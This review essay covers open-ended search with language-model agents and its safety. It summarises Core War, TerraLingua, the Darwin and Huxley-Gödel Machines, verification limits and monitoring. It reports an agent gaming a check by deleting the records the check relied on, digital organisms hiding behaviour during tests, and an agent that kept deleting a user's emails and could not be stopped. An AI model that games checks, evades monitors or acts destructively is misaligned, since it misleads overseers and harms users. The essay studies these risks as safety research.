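If Merton is right, somebody who knows what researchers have just learned could forecast some discoveries without knowing who will make them. That doesn't contradict Stanley and Lehman, who accept that people can foresee results one stepping stone away. Simultaneous discoverers have usually read the same books and use similar instruments, so they are more like two runs restarted from a late saved point than two replays from the beginning. Their agreement is little evidence of whether a second history of science would have reached that point.

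Multiple discoveries also don't show that any particular discovery was inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, two people would reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. Merton had counted 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. In Price's model, nobody picks 368 of the apples, so a world with this many multiple discoveries could still miss more than a third of what was within reach. The model fits less well for discoveries with six or more discoverers. It predicts fewer than one, but Merton found 11, so some discoveries may have been much harder to miss than others.

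Two results can have the same function but different code. Similarly, Newton and Leibniz could solve many of the same problems, but they used different notation and justified their methods differently.

### Convergence in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured function and code separately across 96 runs. The runs used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash each other. In each round of a run, a language model wrote and edited warriors while MAP-Elites kept a variety of them, and the best one joined a list of champions that the next round's warriors had to fight. The search therefore had an objective in every round, but it changed from one round to the next.

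Each run started from a different human-written warrior. To compare the runs, the researchers tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors not used in training. They described a champion's behaviour by its scores in these fights, and its code by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text.

The champions became better all-round fighters over the rounds. Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, which Kumar and colleagues call largely unexpected, but the champions' code remained as varied as before. The convergence in behaviour was weak. It didn't occur in every run, and the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. A designer could therefore predict that late champions will on average be more versatile and more alike than early ones, but could say little about how any single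 champion would fight.

All 96 runs used the same language model, and its tendencies may have made the runs more alike, much as several runs of the rebuilt Picbreeder filled up with images of soda cans. The variety in the code is some evidence against this explanation, since the model's tendencies would presumably show in the code it writes.

When warriors trained only against the previous champion, many cycles arose in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Training against up to ten earlier champions reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

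Although the code didn't converge, it could still be used to predict how well a warrior would perform. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to estimate, from a warrior's embedding, what share of the human-written warriors it would beat or tie with. On warriors left out of the training data, the estimates accounted for about 46% of the variation. Finding the true figure takes 317 simulated fights of 80,000 steps each, and small changes to the code can completely change the result of a fight. Many of the warriors are edited versions of each other, so some of this accuracy may come from similarities between the test warriors and those in the training data. Still, the model can forecast a warrior's overall performance without simulating that warrior's fights and without repeated runs producing the same code, though this doesn't show that anyone can predict the course of a fight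 without running it.

### Divergent societies in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a search-like process with no final goal. Its agents are copies of a language model that live on a grid, look for food, reproduce and die. They can leave written notes, called artifacts, which other agents can read and change. The researchers ran eight versions of this world with five seeds each, stopping each run after 3,000 time steps or when all the agents had died, whichever came first. The table gives averages for six of the eight versions.

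| Version | Steps survived | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671.4 | 5.31 |
| No motivation in the instructions | 1,589.8 | 2.33 |
| Instructions to be creative | 107.8 | 9.62 |
| Longer memory | 755.2 | 2.84 |
| Longer memory and plentiful food | 418.6 | 3.70 |
| Artifacts that nobody can read | 2,250.6 | 3.29 |

Some of these results would help a designer forecast another run. Agents told to be creative wrote a great deal but neglected food and reproduction, so she could expect a new population with those instructions to die out early. She might not have guessed that populations with plentiful food, which the researchers describe as intuitively favourable, would survive only a quarter as long as the standard ones. The averages are rough because each version was run five times, fewer than the nine that Taylor and Hallam recommend.

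Averages are also a poor guide to what kind of society will develop. In one run, an agent left a note ordering everyone to report to a certain place. Other agents answered with manifestos for freedom and voluntary cooperation, and a later note threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration. *TerraLingua* reports that the differences between runs can be traced to specific innovations and forms of organisation.

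Tracing a difference back to a note doesn't prove that the note caused it, or that anyone could have recognised its importance at the time. A stronger test would restart the world many times from just before the note appeared, keeping the note in half the runs and deleting it from the others. Blount, Borland and Lenski did something similar with frozen bacteria, and the test would suit the experimental programme that Ecoffet and colleagues call for. If the two groups of runs developed differently, researchers would know that the note mattered, and how reliably.

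## Whether useful stepping stones can be recognised early

Stanley and Lehman think a stepping stone's value usually becomes clear only after somebody has built on it. For example, deleting a note from half the runs of an artificial world could show that the note mattered, but only after those runs had finished. Several research groups have tried to estimate this value sooner. Their methods differ in how far ahead they predict and in how much of what follows must be observed first.

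### Candidates with varied offspring

Evolvability is a candidate's capacity to yield varied offspring. (Some definitions also require the variation to help the offspring adapt.) Two candidates can behave identically and still differ greatly in evolvability. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, use a toy problem in which a candidate is just two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −5 and 5. Its behaviour is

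*b* = −5 sin(2π*x*₁ / (11 − 1.8*x*₂))

If *x*₁ is 0, the behaviour is 0 whatever *x*₂ is. Raising *x*₁ by 0.5 moves the behaviour to −5, the edge of its range, when *x*₂ is 5, but only to about −0.8 when *x*₂ is −5. Because both candidates start with a behaviour of 0, no score based on present behaviour could separate them.

To measure evolvability, Doncieux and colleagues generate thousands of mutated offspring from a candidate and divide the behaviour space into cells. They record the share of cells the offspring reach and how evenly the offspring spread over those cells. In the maze, for example, a candidate whose offspring land in 500 of the 2,500 cells has a reach of 0.2.

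They compared novelty search with selection for an objective, random selection and a rule that rewarded distance from the explored area. Besides the toy problem, they used Lehman and Stanley's hard maze and a robot arm that pushes a ball. Individual candidates from novelty search were more evolvable than those from the other methods, and this advantage lasted long after the population had covered the reachable space.

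This seems to happen because novelty scores keep changing. Recently explored behaviours become crowded, so the candidates with high scores are often those that behave very differently from their parents, and lineages that can produce such large changes survive. To test this, the researchers restarted the search with a random population and froze the set of behaviours that the program used to measure novelty. Evolvability stayed low, but it soon recovered when the program kept updating the set.

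So novelty search can favour candidates with good prospects without ever estimating those prospects. The measurement itself provides very little foresight. It covers only the next generation and requires producing that generation, which takes 5,000 evaluations per candidate in the maze. It also counts how many places the offspring reach, whether or not any of those places is useful. Doncieux and colleagues defend this by arguing that uniform coverage is the best preparation when nobody knows what will be needed.

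"Inevitable" is probably too strong for the result. Two earlier studies, one with a two-legged robot and one with a narrow-corridor maze, found lower evolvability under novelty search than under an objective. Doncieux and colleagues suspect that working solutions in those tasks were too fragile, so a good candidate lost its novelty before it could leave enough viable offspring. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

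Gašperov and Đurasević (2023), in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*, varied how strictly a program selected for novelty. A simulated robot arm moved a block, and at each of 50 steps the program chose one of 30 offspring as the next parent. Stricter selection tended to produce more varied offspring by the end, with a rank correlation of 0.71. When the program chose at random, evolvability declined. These results agree with Doncieux and colleagues' finding, but they come from one task and a very simplified search with one parent at a time.

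Gašperov and Đurasević also object that counting only a candidate's own offspring ignores later generations. Suppose A's offspring land in cells 1 and 2, and B's in cells 3 and 4. Both candidates reach two cells, but if only cells 3 and 4 lead on to the rest of the space, B is the better stepping stone. They therefore propose counting the cells that a candidate's descendants reach over several generations. A program would first record how often parents in each cell have offspring in each other cell, and then use those frequencies to simulate random paths through the cells.

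This method can estimate prospects any number of generations ahead, but as they acknowledge, the frequencies become available only after a search has explored the whole space. The estimate might still help with a second run of the same search. It also assumes that descendants in the same cell have the same prospects, and the toy problem shows how wrong that assumption can be.

### Behaviour domination

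Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, start from a guess about what useful steps look like. They assume that the likeliest ones are local optima in behaviour space, meaning candidates that do better than others with similar behaviour. In their scheme, candidate *x* dominates candidate *y* if

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*) ≥ *d*(*x*, *y*)

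where *f* is fitness and *d* is the distance between their behaviours. If *x* scores 10 and *y* scores 7, *x* dominates *y* only if their behaviours are at most 3 units apart. A mediocre candidate can therefore survive as long as nothing much better behaves like it. MAP-Elites is a special case, in which the distance is zero within a cell and infinite between cells.

One experiment compared three search methods on an artificial landscape made of a series of claws, each with three toes. The diagonal toe had the highest score but did not lead to the next claw. To get there, the program could combine a candidate from the tip of the horizontal toe with one from the tip of the vertical toe. After 10,000 iterations, the best score averaged 2.55 with selection for fitness, 6.49 with novelty search and 22.41 with an algorithm based on behaviour domination. When the researchers stretched one dimension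 of the behaviour space a hundredfold, the behaviour-domination algorithm lost nearly all of its lead over novelty search (9.57 against 9.36), although a version that adjusted its own distance scale reached 15.68.

The algorithm keeps the two useful toes before they have led anywhere, which is a kind of foresight. But nothing makes it discard the diagonal toe, so it shortens the list of possible stepping stones without identifying the right one. The researchers had also built a landscape in which the useful steps were local optima. The Avida organism that lost more than half its fitness one mutation before EQU appeared was not a local optimum, unless its behaviour was very different from that of its fitter relatives.

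### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Coding agents provide a more practical test. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which such agents rewrite their own programs. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can find such proofs in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result. AlphaEvolve also uses a language model to rewrite programs, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine the rewritten program makes the next revision.

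The archive starts with one simple agent. The search then repeats five steps:

1. It picks parents from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a child.
4. The search tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if the child does well enough.
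5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half of the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick it. The formula amounts to a crude forecast that an agent is promising if it scores well or if the search has seldom built on it.

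After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the whole of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models didn't change during the search. Zhang and colleagues also tried three reduced versions of the search, and the table gives the results on the samples of tasks used for the comparison.

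| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive kept only the latest working agent, and it hardly improved. That isn't a very demanding comparison, because one bad edit handicaps every later agent. A more informative comparison is the version that always built on the best agent. It nearly doubled the first agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, so current performance does help identify which agents are worth building on. But it finished about ten points behind the full method, which sometimes built on lower-scoring agents. On Polyglot, the full method averaged 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3%, compared with 30.0% for the version that always built on the best agent. That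 lead is probably not just luck, though the 30.0% seems to come from a single run.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A search that always followed the highest score would probably not have continued from them. Zhang and colleagues take the dips as evidence of deception, but they could partly be measurement error. On a sample of 60 tasks, an agent with a true solve rate of 40% will score at least six percentage points too high or too low about a third of the time.

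Each proposed improvement is also a forecast that a certain change will help. These forecasts cover only the next edit, and they often fail. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) points out that two agents that both aimed at finer-grained editing scored 23.3% and 40.5%. So even when a language model names a sensible feature, it may be impossible to tell how well a particular version of it will work.

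A high score can also make a worthless step look promising. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the method to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they hadn't. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the records that the check relied on, without solving the problem. Another made real progress but scored lower.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine judges each agent by its own score. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that this confuses being good at coding tasks with producing good descendants. Their method scores an agent's clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It estimates the clade's quality by dividing the number of tests its members have passed by the number they have taken.

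Here is an invented example with two agents that have two children each:

| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Clade's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 12 of 60 and 12 of 60 | 30% |
| B | 18 of 60 | 33 of 60 and 36 of 60 | 48% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to build on B because B has better descendants, even though A is the better coder. For each agent, it draws a random value from a range around the clade's pass rate, and the range is wider when the clade has taken few tests. It then builds on the agent with the highest draw, so it can choose an agent whose clade has taken few tests even when another clade has a higher pass rate.

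Wang and colleagues tested how well different measures correlated with the later success of an agent's descendants. The correlations were roughly 0.27 to 0.44 for methods guided by an agent's own score and about 0.63 to 0.78 for the clade estimate, which corresponds to 40% to 61% of the variation in descendants' success. The method guided by the clade estimate also found a better agent on SWE-bench Verified than earlier methods did, with a pass rate of 56.7%, and used less than half the computing time.

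This is the best evidence so far that a program can recognise a good ancestor before its lineage ends. But the estimate's advantage comes from descendants that already exist. A newly created agent has none, so its clade's pass rate is just its own, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine has no more information about it than the Darwin Gödel Machine would. It can forecast several generations ahead only after the first one or two have been tested. The "curiosity" score that helped MAP-Elites with modular robots worked in much the same way, rising when a robot's offspring succeeded.

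Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of what a clade will eventually achieve would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's machine, provided that only the final agent matters and that proofs use no resources. The theorem identifies the right quantity to predict, but doesn't show that anyone can predict it early.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) discusses a more direct test of how good an ancestor an agent is, in which two agents each try to improve the same starting program. One test compared an agent discovered by search with one engineered by people. After three runs each, their scores were almost equal, at 0.780 and 0.782. In another system, a program that had improved its own method of improving programs did better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. An agent's promise as an ancestor may therefore depend on the language model its descendants run on.

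Other researchers have tried to predict the effect of an edit before testing it. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents change how they modify themselves, and *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) adds predictions to guide the changes. In a typical run, new agents solved 29.5% of ten preliminary tasks with the predictions and 17.0% without them. Having the agents revise every draft once, without predictions, worked almost as well (29.25%), and combining revision with prediction gave 36.5%. The predictions therefore seem to provide some foresight about the effect of a single edit.

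*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes it less important to pick the right lineage to continue. It selects groups of agents as parents, based on both performance and novelty, and the members of a group share records of what they have tried. A useful feature from one lineage can then spread to another.

However, choosing ancestors well may not be worth the resources it takes. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which evolving the code around a language model did not consistently beat using more computation on each task when both had the same budget.

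The Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and *Group-Evolving Agents* all use benchmark scores to decide which agents to build on, so none of them is objective-free. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that comes a little closer. It makes several edits to the same parent and initially checks only that each new agent runs, has the required interfaces and stays within the permitted changes. But each edit is still meant to fix a stated weakness. These experiments show that an agent's score can be a poor guide to its descendants' scores on the same kind of task, but they provide much less evidence about steps towards something nobody has thought of measuring.

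### Asking a language model what is interesting

Novelty alone is not a reliable sign that a stepping stone will be useful. In a 2026 comparison of 15 language models as optimizers, it had almost no relation to the final score. Stanley and Lehman put more trust in people's sense of what is interesting. *OMNI* (2024), which they wrote with Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, uses a language model as a substitute for that sense.

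OMNI chooses training tasks for an agent that learns by trial and error. It first looks for tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since these are neither mastered nor hopeless. Many of these tasks are still pointless, such as collecting slightly more of something the agent can already collect, so OMNI tells a language model what the agent does well and asks which of the other tasks would be interesting. In simulated worlds, agents trained this way learned more than agents given tasks chosen at random or by the success-rate rule alone.

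The language model was mainly good at spotting redundancy. The researchers had added many trivial variations to the list of tasks, and a person could have recognised most of them at a glance. Avoiding obvious repeats leaves a search more time for other tasks. But this only helps choose the next task to learn, and an agent can benefit from a varied list even if nobody knows where any of the tasks will lead. The rebuilt Picbreeder is also a reason for caution, since language models with their default instructions filled its archives with near-duplicates.

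Picbreeder's records would allow a harder test. Researchers could show a language model pictures from the site but not their descendants, ask it which ones led to the most varied later pictures, and compare its answers with the family tree. The tree depends partly on which pictures users happened to notice, so even an excellent judge would get some answers wrong. But if the model did no better than chance, its judgements of what is interesting would be of little use for finding stepping stones.

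### Components that become useful later

The longest forecasts come from a study that doesn't involve evolutionary search. In *Serendipity and Strategy in Rapid Innovation* (2017), Thomas Fink, Martin Reeves and colleagues treat innovation as collecting components and combining them into designs. They measure a component's usefulness by counting the designs that contain it and can be made from the components collected so far. They apply this to letters in words, ingredients in recipes, and software tools in products.

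A component can be nearly useless at first and later become more useful than the others, because a design with many parts is possible only when someone has all of them. If someone has a random fraction *q* of all components, including the one in question, the chance that they have the other parts of an *s*-part design that uses it is about *q*^(*s* − 1).

Suppose component A occurs in 10 two-part designs and component B in 40 four-part designs. The table shows how many designs each would contribute to on average.

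| Share of components collected | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | 20.5 |

Someone who judged by immediate usefulness would choose A over B until they had half of the components. If they knew that B belongs to larger designs, they could predict the reversal and collect B early. Fink and colleagues conclude that such a reversal looks like serendipity to people who didn't expect it and gives people who can predict it an opportunity for strategy.

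This is an exception to the claim that a step's value shows only afterwards, and the forecast can span most of the process. It requires knowing only how large the designs containing each component tend to be, not which designs will appear. But the researchers could check their forecasts against complete lists of words, recipes and products, while an inventor can see only the designs that people can already make. With 10% of the components, she would usually have no example of B in use, and so nothing to extrapolate from. With 30%, she would have about one. She might then recognise B's promise well before B overtook A, if the designs nobody had made yet resembled the ones she had seen.

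## What a designer can establish before and during a run

A designer who misjudges which candidates will be useful usually loses only some computing time, but a single mistake about which will be dangerous may do serious harm. She may therefore want to show beforehand that an open-ended search won't produce a dangerous system, or one with general intelligence, meaning roughly that it is as capable as people at most kinds of thinking.

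### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy. She sets the incentives and conditions for a whole system of innovation but doesn't specify its products. Her intentions can get lost between three levels:

- The ideal objective is what she wants, which normally includes not hurting anyone.
- The explicit incentives are what the program selects for.
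- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

To illustrate this, Ecoffet and colleagues treat biological evolution as if somebody had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution's explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to that goal. Humans evolved their own incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, which used to serve survival and reproduction fairly well. But people now use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

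A search with an objective can fail in the same places. Krcah's jumping creatures, for example, satisfied the explicit incentive without doing what he wanted. Ecoffet and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in open-ended search, because its explicit incentives are usually a guess about what will make the search creative. That seems right for novelty search, which can reward a robot for stopping somewhere new whether or not it behaves safely. They also point out that agents may do better by departing from their explicit incentives. If everybody ruthlessly maximised reproduction, for instance, much of what people value, such as justice and love, would disappear.

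The evidence from biology on whether people can steer such systems is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production. Cane toads released in Australia caused serious ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. One plausible reason for the difference is that breeders can inspect every generation before choosing parents, whereas nobody could recapture all the toads after their release. If so, a designer may achieve more by intervening during a run than by trying to predict its results.

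### Selective discovery

Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for the problem of finding wanted results without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. Besides the benchmark in which no robot may crash, they propose one based on an existing MAP-Elites system that breeds pictures of many kinds of things. The designer lists wanted and forbidden categories, and the search must find very good pictures for all the wanted categories without ever finding one that scores highly in a forbidden category. The search can control which cells supply the parents, and it may be able to use relationships between categories. If rifles are forbidden, for instance, it might avoid breeding from pictures of walking sticks.

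The program can safely check whether a picture breaks the rule because pictures are harmless, but a dangerous robot may do damage during the check. The designer must therefore use earlier tests to predict the danger, and her predictions must be extremely reliable. To have a 95% chance of completing 250,000 evaluations, the limit in the maze experiment, without a harmful one, she needs the chance of harm per evaluation to be below about one in 4.9 million. Showing this with 95% confidence from test results alone would take about 15 million tests without a failure. Even this assumes that the tests are independent and representative, which is doubtful when offspring are near-copies of their parents and the search keeps moving beyond what has been tested.

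She could run the tests in a simulator, but a robot that is safe there may not be safe in reality. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying this gap by training agents in a crude simulator and testing them in a more accurate one, though they acknowledge this is an imperfect substitute for the real world.

### Trying to produce general intelligence

Some researchers want an open-ended search to produce general intelligence. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune proposes building an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn to produce it, so that engineers wouldn't have to design and combine all the parts by hand. The algorithm would search for network architectures, learning methods and training environments. Clune argues that this is the only approach we know can work, because biological evolution has already produced general intelligence once.

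He also thinks this approach is more dangerous than building a system by hand. He expects signs of progress before any breakthrough, but thinks the right combination of ingredients could suddenly start an open-ended process with an amount of computation that had previously achieved little. The first scientist to succeed may not know until afterwards. The resulting system would probably be hard to understand, and if it had evolved in a competitive world, it might have learned violence or deception.

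Clune gives no evidence that such a jump is likely, and the artificial worlds people have built so far have tended to level off. His contrast with other methods also looks weaker than it did in 2019, when he wrote that no amount of computation spent training a computer to generate text would suddenly make it sentient. That may be true, but training on text has since produced models that can write software and help improve mathematical records. So avoiding open-ended search wouldn't necessarily prevent surprisingly general abilities.

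### Why there is no general test for danger or intelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Their proof adds a harmful step to the end of an arbitrary program, so an algorithm that always detected harm would solve the halting problem. They also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence and conclude that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

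*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes the conclusion about intelligence. Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, regardless of how long it takes. A chatbot that needed a year for each reply could compute the same answers as a fast one, but people would probably consider it less intelligent. If intelligence depends partly on speed, the theorem doesn't settle whether an algorithm can detect it. Fox concludes that the question remains open until someone gives a more complete definition of intelligence.

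This is a fair correction, but it doesn't help the designer much, because questions about speed can be undecidable too. Given any program *T*, we can write a program that reads an input of length *n*, simulates *T* for *n* steps, and then keeps running for a long time if *T* has stopped. The new program is fast on every input only if *T* never stops.

General intelligence is also hard to define formally. Clune declines to define it beyond "as smart or smarter than humans". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) points out that people will want to use a general system in more and more environments, which makes it hard to write down its requirements or construct valid tests.

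A designer could replace the definition with a finite test, such as solving 900 of 1,000 listed tasks within an hour each. Anyone could then check a given system in at most 1,000 hours. But a system might fail this test and still be dangerous, or pass it by exploiting a loophole. The test also requires the system to exist already, so there is still no time limit on finding out whether a search will ever produce one that passes.

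No one seems to have published a proposal for a formal check specifically to prevent general intelligence from arising by accident. The closest proposals are about proving that AI systems are safe.

### Systems built to be checked

People can prove things about particular systems even without a general test. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver problem, which asks how many symbols a simple machine with a given number of internal states can write before it stops. No algorithm solves it for every number of states, and in 2016 nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them and proved that no five-state machine can beat the record set in 1989. Some six-state machines remain unsettled.

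Designers can also choose systems that are easier to analyse. Formal verification means proving that a system meets mathematically stated requirements, and *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the aim of doing this for AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives two examples of complex software that has been formally verified, the CompCert compiler and seL4, the core of an operating system. But participants in the workshop it reports on were very sceptical about doing the same for AI.

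In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose starting from parts with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network needs a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers must finish. If a search were limited to such combinations, every candidate would have the property, and the designer would know this before evaluating any of them. That would solve selective discovery for this property, but it would also exclude every design that doesn't fit the rules.

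The method works well for finishing on time, but preserving safety is much harder. Sheth and colleagues note that components that are harmless separately can cause harm together.

Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter, a separate program that checks every output and replaces unacceptable ones with a harmless default. The search can then produce any network, as long as the network always finishes running and its outputs go through the filter. Filtering takes extra time and may make the system less accurate. Melo and colleagues consider writing the program that checks the outputs the main difficulty. A program that checks only one output at a time may approve every step of a harmful plan.

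An agent that calls a network repeatedly may never finish, even if each call finishes. A counter can force it to stop after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues stress that forcing a stop makes questions about the agent's behaviour decidable but doesn't make the behaviour good. They also want the checking to be feasible, so they suggest a limit of about 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second about two weeks.

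In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a proof about today's system may not apply after the system modifies itself. He argues that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that lasting guarantees are possible only for systems that have stopped changing their behaviour.

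That conclusion is too strong if it is meant to cover every individual system. A program could rewrite itself every day but have a fixed outer layer that doubles each whole number before releasing it. Nobody might know what the program would compute next month, but its output would always be even because it couldn't change the outer layer. Gumbau Mezquita can reply that this restriction makes the system less general. He similarly describes existing containment methods as giving up either some freedom to change, quick checking or an exact guarantee.

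A designer could instead demand a new proof for every change. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes an arrangement of this kind. According to The Decoder, it would include software that supplies a proof on demand and secure hardware that controls actions by checking whether they meet a formal specification. In an open-ended search, this could mean rejecting every candidate without a proof.

Requiring a proof for every candidate might make a search far less creative, because many good candidates would have no proof that anyone could find. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving them for the same reason. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) adds that proofs done by hand are extremely arduous and must be redone for every revision of an agent's software. Since a search may produce hundreds of thousands of candidates, proving something once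 about a fixed filter or limit is much more practical than proving it for each candidate.

### Limits on memory, time and access

Limits on memory and running time are easier to guarantee. A program can cap the size of the networks it creates, but the designer still doesn't know what a network of the permitted size can do. A tight limit may also stop the search from finding anything new, much as the fixed list of obstacles did in the original POET. A limit on total computation is much less reassuring if the search starts with a language model than if it starts from scratch.

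Limiting access means controlling what the search and its products can affect. If candidates run on an isolated computer, the search can still explore as widely as before, but the isolation becomes a problem when somebody wants to use the results. Alfonseca and colleagues note that complete isolation would give up the potential benefits of a very capable system, while any communication with it carries some risk.

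A guarantee of isolation also depends on how well the designer knows the channels into and out of the system. A proof that covered only the software, for example, would not have ruled out the radio waves that reached Layzell's evolved circuits.

### Inspecting the archive during a run

A designer can also inspect results during a run and adjust the search. Sheth and colleagues suggest screening every result with a lightweight monitor and passing doubtful ones to a more capable monitor or a person. This allows more variety than banning unfamiliar designs from the start, but it detects a danger only after the search has created it. Inspecting only the archive would also miss candidates the program had already discarded.

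If the program inspects candidates and deletes every one that looks dangerous, the survivors may include those that are best at looking safe. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop reproducing during his test and resumed afterwards. A monitor that doesn't affect selection avoids this problem, but it can't remove harmful lineages.

Sheth and colleagues give a formal account of how a safety judgement can become outdated. They define the estimated risk of a future result *A* as

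*R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ]

where *h* is the harm it does and *M*ₜ is what the observer has learned by time *t*. A certificate fails if an earlier result has an estimated risk below the acceptable level while a later one is above it. But both estimates use what the observer knows at time *t*, so by this formula she has already foreseen the danger. The more worrying case is a later result whose estimated risk is low and whose actual harm is high.

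They also suggest keeping the search within a certain distance of behaviour already known to be safe. If the set of known behaviours is fixed, the search can never go far. If each newly approved behaviour extends the permitted area, the search can eventually go far in small steps, but its safety depends on every approval being right. Limiting how complex or novel each result may be similarly restricts the search, which gives inspectors more time but may exclude valuable large jumps.

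Inspection also requires a reliable way to stop the system. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent that began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. The user could see what was happening but couldn't stop it remotely.

### The unmeasured trade-off

Sheth and colleagues claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their main example is OpenClaw, an AI agent whose users can publish add-on skills. Within 60 days of launch, its registry reportedly had more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. The case shows that a system can grow quickly and have many security problems, but there was no slower or more restricted version to compare it with.

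Some restrictions may even help a search find what its designer wants. The outer walls of the hard maze, for example, made novelty search far more likely to succeed, although they weren't a safety measure.

No experiment published since 2020 seems to have directly measured the trade-off between control and creativity. The picture benchmark would be an easy place to start. Researchers could run it with increasingly strict rules about which cells may supply parents, and record how many wanted categories the search filled, how many forbidden ones it reached and how many evaluations it used. If strict rules prevented most forbidden pictures while the search still filled nearly all the wanted categories, designers could gain a lot of control with little loss of creativity. If wanted pictures disappeared as quickly as forbidden ones, the rules would probably be blocking stepping stones that lead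 to both.
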